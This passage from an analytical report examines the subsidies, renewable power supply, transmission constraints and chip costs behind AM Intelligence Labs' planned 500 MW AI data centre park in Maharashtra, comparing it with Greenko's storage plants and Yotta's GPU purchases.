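If chips counted for neither, the park might not qualify at all. A 500 MW park would cost ₹16,500 crore at the ₹33 crore per megawatt of Uttar Pradesh's older projects, which probably left out AI chips. Even Maharashtra's 2024 estimate of about ₹53,000 crore per park falls short of ₹60,000 crore. A park of the minimum size would therefore probably reach the higher bracket only if its chips counted.

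In older schemes, an "Industrial Promotion Subsidy" was a tax refund. A resolution of the Government of Maharashtra (2018) tied it, for very large projects, to an agreed percentage of eligible investment or to the state's share of the goods and services tax (GST) on first sales within Maharashtra. The state's general industrial policy of 2025 similarly refunds some manufacturers the state GST on their local sales, up to a limit of between 30 and 100 per cent of fixed capital, according to PwC's *Government of Maharashtra notifies the Industries, Investment and Services Policy 2025* (2026). Under such a scheme, the percentage of capital sets the most a company can receive, and the tax on its sales determines what it actually gets.

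The refund is based on "gross" tax, which is the GST a company collects on its sales before the normal deduction for GST paid on its purchases. This helps companies that have just bought a lot of equipment. After buying 250,000 chips, AM Intelligence Labs might owe almost no net tax for years, so a refund of net tax would be worth little.

An AI park might collect too little state GST for its refund to get near the ₹85,500 crore ceiling. The standard GST rate on services is 18 per cent, and the state receives half of it when the seller and the customer are both in Maharashtra. Exports bear no GST, and the tax on sales to other Indian states does not count as Maharashtra's. If each chip earned ₹114 an hour all year, the park's sales would be about ₹25,000 crore a year. If every customer were in Maharashtra, state GST would come to about ₹2,250 crore a year, and reaching the ceiling would take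 38 years. If only a fifth of sales were local, the refund would be about ₹450 crore a year, close to the value of the ₹1 electricity subsidy at full load.

The state's 2019 incentive scheme put the promotion subsidy, the electricity-duty exemption and the stamp-duty waiver under a single yearly cap, according to a summary by the accountant Milind Gujrathi. The total depended on what a company had actually invested rather than what it had announced. The June 2026 notification refers to annual and total limits, which suggests that data centre parks face something similar.

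Neighbouring Gujarat's 2026 policy uses the same percentage as an overall limit, capping all financial help at 75 per cent of eligible fixed capital and spreading payment over up to 20 years, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Gujarat government launches Data Centre Policy 2026-29*. Its direct capital subsidy is much smaller, at 2.5 per cent for projects in the Dholera investment region, according to India Briefing's *Gujarat Data Center Policy 2026-29*.

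The scheme's scale is another reason to doubt that 75 per cent means cash. If all twenty parks invested just ₹60,000 crore each, the state would owe ₹9 lakh crore on a literal reading, nearly eight times the cost of the AM Intelligence Labs project. The 75 per cent is most likely an upper limit on refunds or other payments over many years. But the data centre order may have its own method of payment, and Shetty and Chandra call the subsidy a "grant". A lender would need to see the exact terms before relying on the subsidy.

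### The national tax exemption

Separately, the national government's 2026–27 budget gives eligible foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they provide their services through data centres in India, according to the Press Information Bureau's *बजट 2026-27 भारत के लिए क्लाउड और एआई इंफ्रास्ट्रक्चर के वैश्विक केन्द्र* (2026, on the budget and India as a global centre for cloud and AI infrastructure). The exemption covers services to overseas customers. Krishnan reported that services to Indian customers remain taxable.

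Without the exemption, Indian tax officials might treat the machines a foreign company uses in India to run its services as a taxable business there, and claim tax on part of its profits from customers elsewhere. The exemption removes this risk for, for example, an American cloud company that rents chips near Mumbai to serve customers in Singapore.

AM Intelligence Labs is an Indian company, so it would not get the exemption, but it would gain if the exemption made foreign companies more willing to rent its machines. The exemption is aimed at the kind of global cloud company that AM Group hoped to attract in Uttar Pradesh.

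The national exemption may conflict with the state's 75 per cent subsidy. If the state pays the subsidy by refunding GST, the park would get the largest refunds by serving customers in Maharashtra, but the national exemption encourages foreign companies to use the park to serve customers abroad. The more of its services the park exported, the less state GST there would be to refund.

### The arguments for and against the subsidies

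In 2024 the state argued that data centres were driving up energy use and that India needed green technology to become carbon neutral by 2070. It also expected long-term tax revenue and skilled jobs, according to Construction World's *Maharashtra to make Rs 1.6 trillion Green Integrated Data Centre Parks*. The 2026 changes weakened the environmental argument, because a park can now get up to 49 per cent of the power for its core activities from any source, including coal, and still receive subsidies.

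The state's finances will benefit once the incentive period ends, according to Mhamunkar (2024) in *Maharashtra Cabinet Approves Green Integrated Data Centre Parks*. That could be 20 years after a park opens. Until then the state gives up the taxes it would collect most directly from a data centre, namely stamp duty, electricity duty and possibly its share of GST. It would still gain from the wages and local spending of staff and contractors. By the time full taxes begin, the owners will have had to replace the original chips perhaps three or four times, and they could put the new ones elsewhere.

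Competition between states is probably the best argument for the subsidies. Maharashtra wants Mumbai to host about 70 per cent of India's data centre capacity, its industries secretary, P Anbalagan, told Infralogic (*Maharashtra state seeks partnerships for data centres*), but other states want the same projects. Gujarat's policy took effect a month after Maharashtra's changes and has the same 51 per cent green power minimum, but it accepts smaller projects, starting at 150 MW. Karnataka waives electricity duty for five years and helps pay for green power, Shetty and Chandra write. In October 2026 S&P Global ranked Telangana's data centre policy first in the country, with Maharashtra among the leaders, according to Free Press Journal's *Telangana Leads India's Data Centre Policy Rankings* (2026).

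AM Intelligence is well placed to use this competition, since it has projects in Uttar Pradesh, Andhra Pradesh and Telangana and can put its chips wherever the terms are best. A state that offered nothing might lose the project. But when every state matches the others' offers, companies collect more public money and may build about the same amount overall.

In the state's upper house, Shiv Sena member Manisha Kayande questioned how many jobs data centres really create and raised their use of land, power and water. The industries minister, Uday Samant, promised an expert committee and said the projects would not harm people's livelihoods, according to IANS's *Maharashtra plans expert panel to assess environmental impact of data centres* (2026). He also said that cooling and other operations would use treated wastewater, according to Deshmukh's *Maharashtra To Form Expert Panel On Data Centres'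 Water Consumption* (2026). *Maharashtra To Soon Have A Data Centre Policy* (Gajara, 2026) reported that the state was drafting rules on sites and noise by September.

Kayande's point about jobs is strong. At 70 per cent load, the ₹1 electricity subsidy alone comes to about ₹77 lakh (roughly $80,000) for each of the 8,000 promised jobs. At the rate of job creation the state estimated in 2024, the park would create only about 2,500 jobs, including indirect ones, and the subsidy would be around ₹2.5 crore per job.

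Other critics doubt that hosting data centres gives India much influence over AI. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Krishnan that data centres add servers and storage but not the ability to build advanced AI. Gupta said India could end up mainly hosting equipment for foreign firms without more spending on research, people and Indian data. AM Intelligence's plan to rent out machines and sell tokens fits that description fairly well, though Indian researchers and start-ups could also rent the machines.

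Divij Joshi, of the London think tank ODI Global, suggested that light environmental regulation and quick access to land might attract companies more than the national tax break does. If so, the state could offer less money and still get many of the same projects. Mumbai's record also suggests this. Mumbai and its surroundings already had more than half of India's data centre capacity in October 2024, according to w.media. The park scheme had not produced anything by then, and the 2023 policy gave new data centres in the area's cities no ₹1 subsidy.

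That record is less useful for judging AI parks. Banks and streaming services pay to be near Mumbai's customers and undersea cables, but a company training an AI model can use chips almost anywhere with enough power. Jyoti Panday of the Internet Governance Project said that Mumbai's infrastructure constraints are real and could get worse. If they did, cheaper inland sites would become more attractive. Maharashtra may have to pay more to keep AI parks near Mumbai than it has paid for ordinary data centres.

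## Running 500 MW on renewable electricity

Telangana Today reported that the state said in an official release that AM Intelligence Labs would develop the park "entirely on renewable energy". That phrase could describe two very different arrangements.

Under annual matching, a company buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses. Its data centre can run on coal power all night if the company buys enough solar or wind power at other times, possibly from another state. Hourly matching requires renewable power for every hour the machines run, including windless nights.

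Annual matching is easier and more common. According to Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026), Amazon says it "matched" all of its 2025 electricity use with renewable energy, but this does not mean every site ran on carbon-free power every hour. Annual matching, like hourly matching, can still cut emissions if the money pays for new wind and solar plants. Both do much less if a company buys the output of existing plants, because those plants' other customers then have to find power elsewhere.

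AM Intelligence's parent group has come close to promising hourly matching in Uttar Pradesh. AM Group promised "24/7 carbon-free" power there from wind, solar and pumped storage in January 2026, and "firm and on demand" carbon-free energy in a February press release. Both phrases imply clean power at all hours, but the group did not say how it would measure this or who would check. It also intends to buy some power from the grid, according to Construction World's *AM Group Launches Rs 25 bn Renewable Powered AI Platform*. The state's phrase for the Maharashtra project does not specify either arrangement.

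### How much generation and storage the park needs

A park that draws 500 MW continuously uses 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, or 4.38 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. One GWh is a million units on an electricity bill, and one TWh is a billion. At an average load of 70 per cent, the amounts below would be 30 per cent lower.

A good Indian solar park produces about 25 per cent of its theoretical maximum over a year. CARE Ratings gives a similar figure, 23 to 25 per cent, for Greenko's wind, solar and hydroelectric plants combined. At 25 per cent, the data centre park would need 2,000 MW of solar panels to match its annual electricity use.

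Hourly matching also requires storage. If the panels cover the park's needs for ten hours a day, the other 14 hours require 7 GWh from storage. The largest single-site battery installation outside China holds 3.37 GWh, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Adani Green commissions 1990 MWh BESS and 50 MW solar project* (2026). The park would need about twice that capacity, recharged every day.

Pumped storage also loses some electricity, typically returning 75 to 80 per cent of what it takes in. At 80 per cent, the panels have to send 8.75 GWh into storage for it to return 7 GWh, which raises the requirement to about 2,290 MW of panels.

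Adding wind would reduce the storage needed, because wind turbines also run at night. Suppose the park had 1,000 MW of wind turbines, also producing 25 per cent of their maximum. On an average day they would supply 250 MW around the clock, so storage would have to provide only 3.5 GWh a night. Allowing for losses, the park would also need about 1,150 MW of solar panels, bringing the total to 2,150 MW of wind and solar capacity.

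Output also varies with the seasons. CARE Ratings reported that Greenko's plants ran at 30.2 per cent of their maximum from April to September 2024. The full-year average was 23 to 25 per cent, which implies about 16 to 20 per cent in the following six months. At 18 per cent, the mixed supply would fall short by an average of about 150 MW for half the year, or about 650 GWh in total. That is nearly 60 times what Greenko's largest operating storage plant can hold, so the company could not store enough summer power to cover the winter. It would have to build more plants or buy power from others.

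| Supply | Wind and solar plants | From storage each night |
|---|---|---|
| Solar only, ignoring losses | 2,000 MW | 7 GWh |
| Solar only, with storage losses | 2,290 MW | 7 GWh |
| Wind and solar, with storage losses | 2,150 MW | 3.5 GWh |
| Wind and solar, sized for the weaker half of the year | 3,000 MW | 3.5 GWh |

The last row probably overstates the need a little, because Greenko's plants in 2024 were mostly wind and hydroelectric, which generate the most during the monsoon. A supply with more solar would vary less. But every row assumes average weather. On a night with no wind, the park would need the full 7 GWh even with the mixed supply.

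Greenko's existing contracts suggest that buyers accept less than full hourly matching. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal Nippon Steel India agreed to take 250 MW around the clock from a 975 MW wind and solar project with storage, according to CleanTechnica's *Greenko Lands Two Deals For India Pumped Hydro Storage Project* (2022). Unless the plants average more than 25 per cent of their capacity, that project has no margin for storage losses or a weak season, so the steelmaker may well need other power at times. At the same ratio, a 500 MW park would need 1,950 MW of wind and solar.

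Greenko's partner Serentica was more explicit, offering customers more than 95 per cent renewable energy overall and an assured 85 per cent in each 15-minute block, according to Energy-Storage.news' *India’s Greenko and Serentica in pumped hydro-enabled 1.5GWh renewable energy deal*. On those terms, the Maharashtra park could take up to 219 GWh a year from other sources, and as much as 75 of its 500 MW could come from coal in any 15-minute block. That would be a good result for a data centre, but it falls short of running "entirely" on renewable electricity.

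These estimates depend on whether the 500 MW includes cooling, which officials did not specify. AM Group described the first 350 MW in Uttar Pradesh as "compute capacity", so its figures may cover only the computers. If so, and if cooling and other equipment added 30 per cent, the Maharashtra site would draw 650 MW and use 5.7 TWh a year. It would need about 2,800 MW of wind and solar plants, before allowing for seasonal variation.

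If the 500 MW covers the whole site, only part of it is available for computing. Nvidia says that as little as 60 per cent of a data centre's power does useful AI work, and that failures and restarts consume about 10 per cent (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*). At 60 per cent, only 300 MW would do useful AI work.

### Greenko's pumped storage plants

A pumped storage plant has two reservoirs at different heights. Pumps lift water to the upper one when power is plentiful, and the water runs back down through turbines when power is scarce. A cubic metre of water that falls 100 metres releases about 0.27 kilowatt-hours of electricity before losses, so a large plant needs a lot of water and a steep site.

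Greenko's plant at Pinnapuram, in the Kurnool district of Andhra Pradesh, has reservoirs that each hold about 37 million cubic metres of usable water. Its eight machines work as both pumps and turbines. They can pump for 7.7 hours and then generate up to 1,680 MW for 6.7 hours, producing 11,250 megawatt-hours (MWh), according to Power Line's *Addressing Intermittency* (2025). Greenko fills the reservoirs once from an existing irrigation reservoir, then reuses the water and adds more to replace what evaporates, according to a project document published by the UNFCCC, the UN climate body.

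A storage plant is rated in megawatts, the rate at which it can deliver energy, and in megawatt-hours, the total it can deliver before it needs recharging. If the park ran only on solar power, it would use 30 per cent of Pinnapuram's turbine capacity at night but 62 per cent of its stored energy.

| Greenko plant | State | Power | Storage | Status | Rough distance to Mumbai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
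| Pinnapuram | Andhra Pradesh | 1,680 MW | 11,250 MWh | running | 650 km |
| Gandhi Sagar | Madhya Pradesh | 1,920 MW | 10,326 MWh | first of nine units running | 650 km |
| Saundatti | Karnataka | 1,600 MW | – | under construction, due December 2027 | 450 km |
| Nayagaon | Maharashtra | 2,000 MW | – | survey stage, expected 2029–30 | 300 km |

The power ratings and most of the dates come from *Status of Pumped Storage Development in India* (2026) by the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), India's national planning body for electricity. The CEA report counts all of Pinnapuram as operating and dates the last machine's start to October 2025. Two months later, CARE Ratings wrote that 480 MW still lacked approvals. The last three machines to start total exactly 480 MW, so they probably began running before Greenko could operate them commercially.

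Gandhi Sagar's first unit was running by 18 November 2026, when Madhya Pradesh's chief minister, Mohan Yadav, inaugurated it, according to Free Press Journal's *MP CM Mohan Yadav Inaugurates Unit Of ₹11,500 Crore Gandhi Sagar Pumped* (2026). Greenko aims to have the whole plant in commercial operation by June 2027, according to Shukla's *Country’s largest power plant at Gandhi Sagar to start soon* (2026). That would be in time for the Maharashtra park's first phase. However, Yadav said the plant would help Madhya Pradesh keep its own power on around the clock.

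Nayagaon, the only Greenko site in Maharashtra on the CEA's list, could help only with the second phase. Greenko took about three years to get from the CEA's approval to the first machines at Pinnapuram, and just under two at Gandhi Sagar. Nayagaon still lacked that approval in June 2026, so it could open in 2029–30, but with little room for delay.

Greenko has also promised much of its storage to others. According to pv magazine (2022), NTPC, a state-owned power producer, contracted for 3,000 MWh for 25 years. The renewable developer Ayana has a 6,000 MWh arrangement, according to Energy-Storage.news' *India’s Greenko, Ayana Renewable create 6,000MWh ‘template’*. The Adani group agreed to use about 6,000 MWh, and Serentica agreed to 1,500 MWh. These four deals total 16,500 MWh, compared with about 21,600 MWh at Pinnapuram and Gandhi Sagar together.

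The remaining 5,100 MWh would cover an average night for a park with both wind and solar, but not for one with solar alone. This rough estimate leaves out two other customers, ArcelorMittal and the government's solar agency, SECI. Some of the older deals may also have changed, and a plant can fill and empty more than once a day. The first phase looks much more manageable, since 200 MW with the same mix of wind and solar would need only about 1,400 MWh a night.

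The park would also compete with the founders' other projects for renewable electricity. AM Green's ammonia plant at Kakinada is to run on Greenko's wind, solar and storage, according to Power Line's *Greenko* (2026). Ammonia made this way takes roughly 10 MWh of electricity per tonne, so a plant producing a million tonnes a year would use about 10 TWh annually, more than twice as much as the Maharashtra park. AM Green has also sought power outside Greenko, signing a non-binding agreement with Coal India in May 2025 for 4.5 GW of renewable energy for hydrogen and ammonia.

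The group's data centre in Andhra Pradesh, the same state as Pinnapuram, is another competitor. Business Standard reported that it has a planned capacity of 512 MW and that the state's August 2026 order gave the company two years and four months to build it. The deadline is therefore December 2028, the same year as the first phase in Maharashtra.

Power Line put Greenko's operating capacity at 9.4 GW in March 2026. Running at 24 per cent of that capacity, its plants would produce about 2.3 GW on average. The Maharashtra park would use more than a fifth of this output, and the group's target of 2 GW of AI computing would use nearly 90 per cent. Greenko has already sold most of its output under long contracts, so most of the power for the AI sites will have to come from new plants.

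Greenko plans to have about 100 GWh of storage by the end of the decade. Pinnapuram and the first Gandhi Sagar unit provide only about an eighth of that, although OXMIQ Labs wrote as if all of it already existed.

### The claim of cheap power

OXMIQ also wrote that AM Intelligence's carbon-free energy costs "50–70% below conventional data center power costs". It did not give the price in rupees, the conventional cost it used for comparison, or the country that cost applies to.

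Developers in India bid less than ₹3 a unit to supply power from new wind and solar projects, but storage costs extra. Energy-Storage.news reported that Greenko's bid for the NTPC contract worked out at $58 per MWh for one cycle a day, or about ₹4.8 a unit at the exchange rate of the time. Greenko claimed that more than one cycle a day could halve that cost.

In the example with both wind and solar, 8.5 of every 12 units go straight to the park and 3.5 pass through storage. If wind and solar power costs ₹3 a unit and storage adds ₹4.8, the average cost is about ₹4.6 a unit, including the power lost in storage. At the lower storage price, the average is about ₹3.9. Neither figure includes the cost of delivery to Mumbai or of extra plants for the half of the year when wind and solar generate less.

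A price of ₹4.6 a unit would be 50 per cent below the usual price if data centres normally paid ₹9.2, and 70 per cent below if they paid more than ₹15, or about 16 US cents. Large users in parts of Europe pay that much, but Indian ones generally pay far less. The claimed saving of 50 per cent is therefore plausible at the power plant's gate, but 70 per cent is not, at least by Indian standards.

Greenko's wind company at Pinnapuram has a 25-year agreement to sell to the Greenko group at ₹4.84 a unit, according to CARE Ratings. With wind at that price, the average in the example rises to about ₹5.5. The buyer and seller are related companies, so an outsider might pay a different price. Energy-Storage.news' *Greenko wins NTPC energy storage tender in India with pumped hydro proposal* gives an older price of 5.4 US cents a unit for wind and solar power with storage from Pinnapuram. People in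 the industry thought it was the lowest such bid in the world at the time. For even that price to be 50 to 70 per cent below the usual one, data centres would normally have to pay between 11 and 18 cents.

The claim is easier to defend with annual matching, because power at ₹3 without storage is half of ₹6 and 70 per cent below ₹10. But that power would not be "firm and on demand", and the company would have to pay another supplier to keep the machines running at night.

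### Getting the power to Mumbai

Under open access, power from Pinnapuram would travel over the national grid, then Maharashtra's, and possibly a local distributor's lines. The company would pay to use each network and bear the losses along the way. Every 1 per cent of losses would be about 44 GWh a year.

It may also owe surcharges to the local distributor. Indian distributors charge businesses more so they can charge farmers and poorer households less. When a big customer buys power elsewhere, the surcharges make up for some of the lost revenue.

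Charges of ₹1 a unit would cancel out the state's ₹1 electricity subsidy. If charges were ₹2, power that costs ₹4.6 at the plant would reach Mumbai at ₹6.6, which would be half the usual price only if other data centres paid more than ₹13.

A company can avoid the surcharges if it counts as a "captive" user, which generally means owning at least 26 per cent of a power plant and using at least 51 per cent of its output. ArcelorMittal Nippon Steel agreed to invest in and own part of its 975 MW project. AM Intelligence Labs could do the same, but it would need more than the ₹1.14 lakh crore unless that figure already includes power plants. The founders' stake in Greenko would probably not be enough, because the test applies to the user's own share of the plant.

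Transmission capacity can also be short, both where power is generated and where it is used. In Andhra Pradesh, Greenko had to delay a 2.1 GW solar project because the transmission lines were not ready. *'Dirty Energy Empire'* (Sushmita, 2025), an investigation with the news organisation SourceMaterial, reports that rising demand is straining the grid in Mumbai. Companies that host Amazon's computers there have bought 41 diesel generators as backup against blackouts and want to install more.

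How much this affects the park depends on its site, because bringing new high-voltage lines into the crowded city is harder than connecting a site on the mainland in Raigad or Navi Mumbai. Officials did not name a site in May 2026. A major new line often takes three years or more, including planning the route and getting permits, so the first 200 MW, due in 2028, will probably have to use existing substations or ones that grid companies are already building. The second phase leaves more time for a new line if the company settles on a site soon.

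If the company stores power in Andhra Pradesh, the lines to Mumbai carry a steady 500 MW. If it stores the power near Mumbai, the park has a reserve nearby in case a distant line fails, but the lines have to carry up to about 1,400 MW at midday in the example with wind and solar.

Other companies are building pumped storage near Mumbai. The CEA expects JSW Energy's 1,500 MW Bhavali plant in December 2028, Tata Power's 1,000 MW Bhivpuri plant in February 2029 and Torrent Power's 3,000 MW Karjat plant in December 2029. AM Intelligence could rent storage from one of them for the second phase. But the plants would come too late for most or all of 2028, and renting would weaken the group's claim to run on energy it owns.

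### Mumbai's coal plants

Two coal plants that serve Mumbai were due to close in 2024, Sushmita reported. Tata's plant is in Mahul, on the city's eastern seafront, and Adani's is north of the city. In late 2023 the authorities reversed the decision to close them, after Tata argued that demand was rising too fast for Mumbai to do without coal. Tata's plant was allowed to run for at least five more years, so it could still be running when the AI park opens.

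Data centres were the largest single reason Tata gave for the extra demand. Adani said "most" of the new demand it expected would come from them. Both companies had an interest in keeping their plants open, and economic growth and increasing use of air conditioning also raise India's electricity demand. Still, their statements are good evidence that data centres helped keep the coal plants running.

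People in Mahul suffer much of the harm from Tata's power plant. It causes nearly a third of the area's fine-particle pollution, according to Manoj Kumar of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. Mahul also has three refineries and 16 chemical factories, so it would remain polluted without the plant.

Leaked records show that Amazon's 16 data centres in Mumbai used 624,518 MWh in 2023. At full load, the AM Intelligence park would use seven times as much. Ankit Saraiya, who runs the power equipment company Techno & Electric Engineering, expects data centres to consume a third of Mumbai's energy by 2030, though the company stands to gain from such growth.

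Amazon's spokeswoman, Kylee Yonas, replied that the company did not cause Mumbai's "emission challenges". She said that it had supported 53 solar and wind projects in India, including a 99 MW wind project in Maharashtra, and that together they could generate more than 4 million MWh a year once all were running. That is over six times Amazon's 2023 electricity use in Mumbai, according to the leaked records, so Amazon has a strong case if generation and use are compared over a whole year. But solar plants elsewhere in India cannot replace a coal plant in Mumbai at night without storage and enough transmission.

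AM Intelligence would face the same criticism if it relied on annual matching. With enough new renewable plants, storage and transmission capacity, the park could run without adding much to coal demand. If any of these were late, the company would have to delay the park, reduce its electricity use or take power from the ordinary grid.

Maharashtra's cabinet approved a ₹12,303 crore project to raise the renewable share of the state's grid from 17 to 50 per cent by 2030, according to Prokerala's *Maha Cabinet waives stamp duty on intra-group land transfers* (2026). It is unclear whether the 50 per cent target refers to generating capacity or to electricity produced. If it refers to capacity, renewables would supply much less than half of the electricity, because wind and solar plants produce on average only about a quarter of their maximum output.

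The state is also adding 16,000 MW of solar power so that farmers can irrigate during the day, but this will supply little electricity to a data centre at night. Even if half of the state's electricity were renewable by 2030, a park that relied on the grid alone would fall just short of the 51 per cent renewable share required for state subsidies.

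## What the company's 2026 chip orders say about the cost

AM Intelligence announced its first firm chip order on 25 August 2026, a little over three months after the Maharashtra signing. By October it had ordered about 29,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and given a price for 400 MW of computing capacity. The company has not assigned any of these chips to Maharashtra, but the orders can be compared with the May announcement. Each chip needs about 70 per cent more power than the Maharashtra plan allows per chip, and the company's later plans cost between 1.7 and 2.8 times as much per megawatt as the Maharashtra plan.

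### The Hyderabad order

The August order covers 9,000 Rubin GPUs for a 30 MW data centre in Hyderabad, Telangana, with delivery in the first quarter of 2027, according to Entrepreneur India's *AM Intelligence to Deploy One of Asia’s First NVIDIA Vera Rubin Clusters* (2026). Nvidia will supply them in Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, each of which links 72 GPUs so that they work like one large computer. The order therefore comes to 125 racks, each with a 240-kilowatt share of the site's power.

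Some reports overstated the order by describing 9,000 GPUs as 9,000 "systems". The word appeared in Bloomberg's account, which Taipei Times carried, and in Free Press Journal. A Vera Rubin system is a whole rack, so 9,000 of them would hold 648,000 GPUs and need more than 2 GW. The company expects the site to deliver about 450 exaFLOPS (450 billion billion calculations a second) when running AI models at low precision. That works out to 50 petaFLOPS for each of the 9,000 units, which is Nvidia's rating for a single Rubin GPU.

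The same reports linked the company's $8 billion budget to its goal of 1 GW of computing capacity. But Entrepreneur India reported that the company expected to spend "more than USD 8 billion" on an initial 200 MW, with 1 GW as a longer-term target. The 200 MW figure must be the right one, because $8 billion spread over 1 GW would be only about $27,000 per GPU, including the building, cooling and network. In October the company said it had committed $6 billion to its first 100 MW.

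Mahesh Kolli told Bloomberg that a US customer has already bought the initial capacity, but he declined to name the buyer because of a non-disclosure agreement. He said customers were "hunting desperately" for computing power and that undersea cables let American companies use machines in India with a delay of about 300 milliseconds. That delay is noticeable in a spoken conversation with an AI model but matters little for training one. The company also listed developers of Indian AI models among its customers. If the American buyer has taken all of Hyderabad's first 30 MW, those developers will have to wait for later machines.

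If Maharashtra pays its 75 per cent subsidy by refunding tax on local sales, the park would have little tax to reclaim from serving a similar customer.

### The orders for India and Malaysia

On 5 October the company announced two more binding orders, totalling 20,000 Rubin GPUs. They will go to sites in Malaysia and India with about 70 MW of capacity, and delivery is due in the second quarter of 2027. The company has not published the split between the two countries or the location of the Indian site. These details come from 中央社's *AM Intelligence擴大在印度和馬來西亞的NVIDIA Vera Rubin人工智慧工廠規模* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's own release.

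The three orders total about 29,000 GPUs and nearly 100 MW. Anil Chalamalasetty said the new sites would follow the Hyderabad design, with liquid cooling and enough power per rack to run later generations of chips in the same space. That could reduce the cost of a long-lived park, since the company would not have to rebuild the halls each time it replaced the chips.

The company then plans to add another 300 MW within 15 months, by about January 2028, for more than $20 billion, according to a PTI report carried by Rediff. The full 400 MW would be spread over India, the United States, Europe and Malaysia. It is not clear whether any of it would be part of the Maharashtra park, whose first 200 MW is due in 2028.

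The company's cost per megawatt rose by half between August and October. The August plan works out at $40 million per megawatt, the first 100 MW at $60 million, and the next 300 MW at about $67 million. The August and October figures cannot both describe the same project. If the first 100 MW cost $6 billion, about $2 billion of the August budget would be left for the second 100 MW, which is not enough to buy the chips.

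The company has not explained the increase. It may have left something out of the August figure, such as buildings or storage, or "more than" $8 billion may have meant much more. Prices also rose, though not by half in six weeks. The October figures probably deserve more weight because they are more recent and the company has signed orders for the first 100 MW, though the other 300 MW is still only a plan.

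### Power and cost per chip

The Maharashtra plan allows 2 kilowatts and about $48,000 per chip. Power per GPU is 3.3 kilowatts in Hyderabad and 3.5 in the October orders. These figures include the GPU's share of the other equipment in the rack and probably of the cooling.

At those rates, 500 MW would run between 143,000 and 150,000 Rubin GPUs, about 100,000 fewer than the state announced. To run all 250,000, the park would need between 830 and 875 MW, and up to three-quarters more wind and solar power.

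Other buyers of recent Nvidia chips also plan for more than 2 kilowatts per chip. Firebird, a company in Armenia, intends to install more than 70,000 GPUs from the Rubin generation and the one before it, Blackwell, on 300 MW by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. That is as much as 4.3 kilowatts per GPU, perhaps because the site has spare power capacity. The American company Global AI is installing 7,000 GB300s, a late Blackwell model, with 16 MW for the computers, excluding cooling, according to a press release on Content Engine. That is 2.3 kilowatts per chip.

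The difference in cost is larger.

| Plan | Capacity | Cost | Per megawatt | At that rate, 500 MW costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra, May | 500 MW | about $12 billion | $24 million | $12 billion |
| First 200 MW, August | 200 MW | over $8 billion | $40 million | $20 billion |
| First 100 MW, October | 100 MW | $6 billion | $60 million | $30 billion |
| Next 300 MW, October | 300 MW | over $20 billion | $67 million | $33 billion |

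500 MW would cost between ₹1.9 lakh crore and about ₹3.2 lakh crore, compared with the ₹1.14 lakh crore in the agreement. At $60 million per megawatt, the 200 MW first phase would use up the entire $12 billion.

The first 100 MW works out at about $207,000 per GPU, more than four times the Maharashtra figure. A Rubin GPU does far more work than an older chip, so a high price does not make it bad value. The company says the new racks can cut the cost of producing tokens by up to 90 per cent compared with the previous generation, though the saving depends on the model and how busy the machines are.

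The higher price makes cheap electricity less important to the business case. To recover $207,000 per GPU over five years of constant use, the company would have to earn about ₹449 an hour from each one. Electricity, at Greenko's average price of ₹4.9 a unit, would add only ₹17 an hour. That would be less than 4 per cent of the total, compared with about 9 per cent on the May figures. At the August price of $40 million per megawatt, the share would be about 5 per cent.

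Kolli told Bloomberg that energy prices "play a huge part" in the economics of tokens and that the group was among the world's cheapest providers of AI computing. But on the company's figures, halving the price of electricity would cut the total cost by only about 2 per cent. A lower interest rate or a better price from Nvidia would save much more.

### What Yotta pays

The best Indian comparison is Yotta, a data centre company that already rents out Nvidia chips. In February 2026 it announced a cluster of 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for more than $2 billion (Yotta, 2026), or about $96,000 per GPU. The chips would go mainly into a 60 MW building in Greater Noida, near Delhi, with additional capacity at Navi Mumbai.

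A later report gives a total of about $2.8 billion for the same number of chips, or $135,000 each, and a completion date of 30 September 2026 instead of August (Particle.news' *Gorilla, Yotta Unveil $2.8 Billion India AI Compute Expansion With 20,736 B300*). The larger total may cover more equipment and services, so it is not necessarily a price increase.

In August Yotta went further and planned to order 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs in India's largest AI* (2026). The trade site Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* valued the plan at $7.5 billion, or only about $79,000 per chip, even though more than half are Rubins.

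AM Intelligence's cost per chip is more than twice Yotta's, and the reason is unclear. Yotta already owns data centres, so its figures may leave out land, buildings and power equipment, but these would add only about $22,000 per GPU at the cost of ordinary Indian data centre projects. AM Intelligence's $6 billion may also cover storage, spare parts, power supply, interest during construction or a more expensive building in Malaysia. The company has not published a breakdown.

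The October figures may therefore overstate what a park in Maharashtra has to cost. At Yotta's lowest figure of $79,000 per GPU, 145,000 GPUs would cost about $11.5 billion. Buildings and power equipment for 500 MW would bring the total to roughly $14.7 billion, or ₹1.4 lakh crore. At $96,000 per GPU, the total would be about $17 billion. The May budget is too small even at the lower price, and it would have to pay for about 100,000 more GPUs than this estimate assumes.

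Yotta's contracts also give some idea of what customers will pay. Nvidia agreed to take roughly half of the 20,736 GPUs for four years for more than $1 billion, or about $2.75 (₹261) per GPU per hour. AM Intelligence would need to earn about 1.8 times as much per GPU per hour just to cover its equipment and electricity over five years. Customers might well pay that in 2027, since Rubin is a much faster chip, but they are less likely to in 2031, when it will be competing with several newer generations.

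### The Visakhapatnam approval

In August 2026, the government of Andhra Pradesh approved the group's site near Visakhapatnam, which has a planned capacity of 512 MW. That is almost exactly the size of the Maharashtra park, but the investment is ₹31,387 crore, just over a quarter as much.

That sum almost certainly excludes AI chips, though Business Standard does not say so. If each GPU used as much power as those in the Hyderabad order, the site could hold about 150,000 of them. The whole investment would come to only about $21,500 per GPU, including land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Yotta pays several times that per GPU for chips and servers alone.

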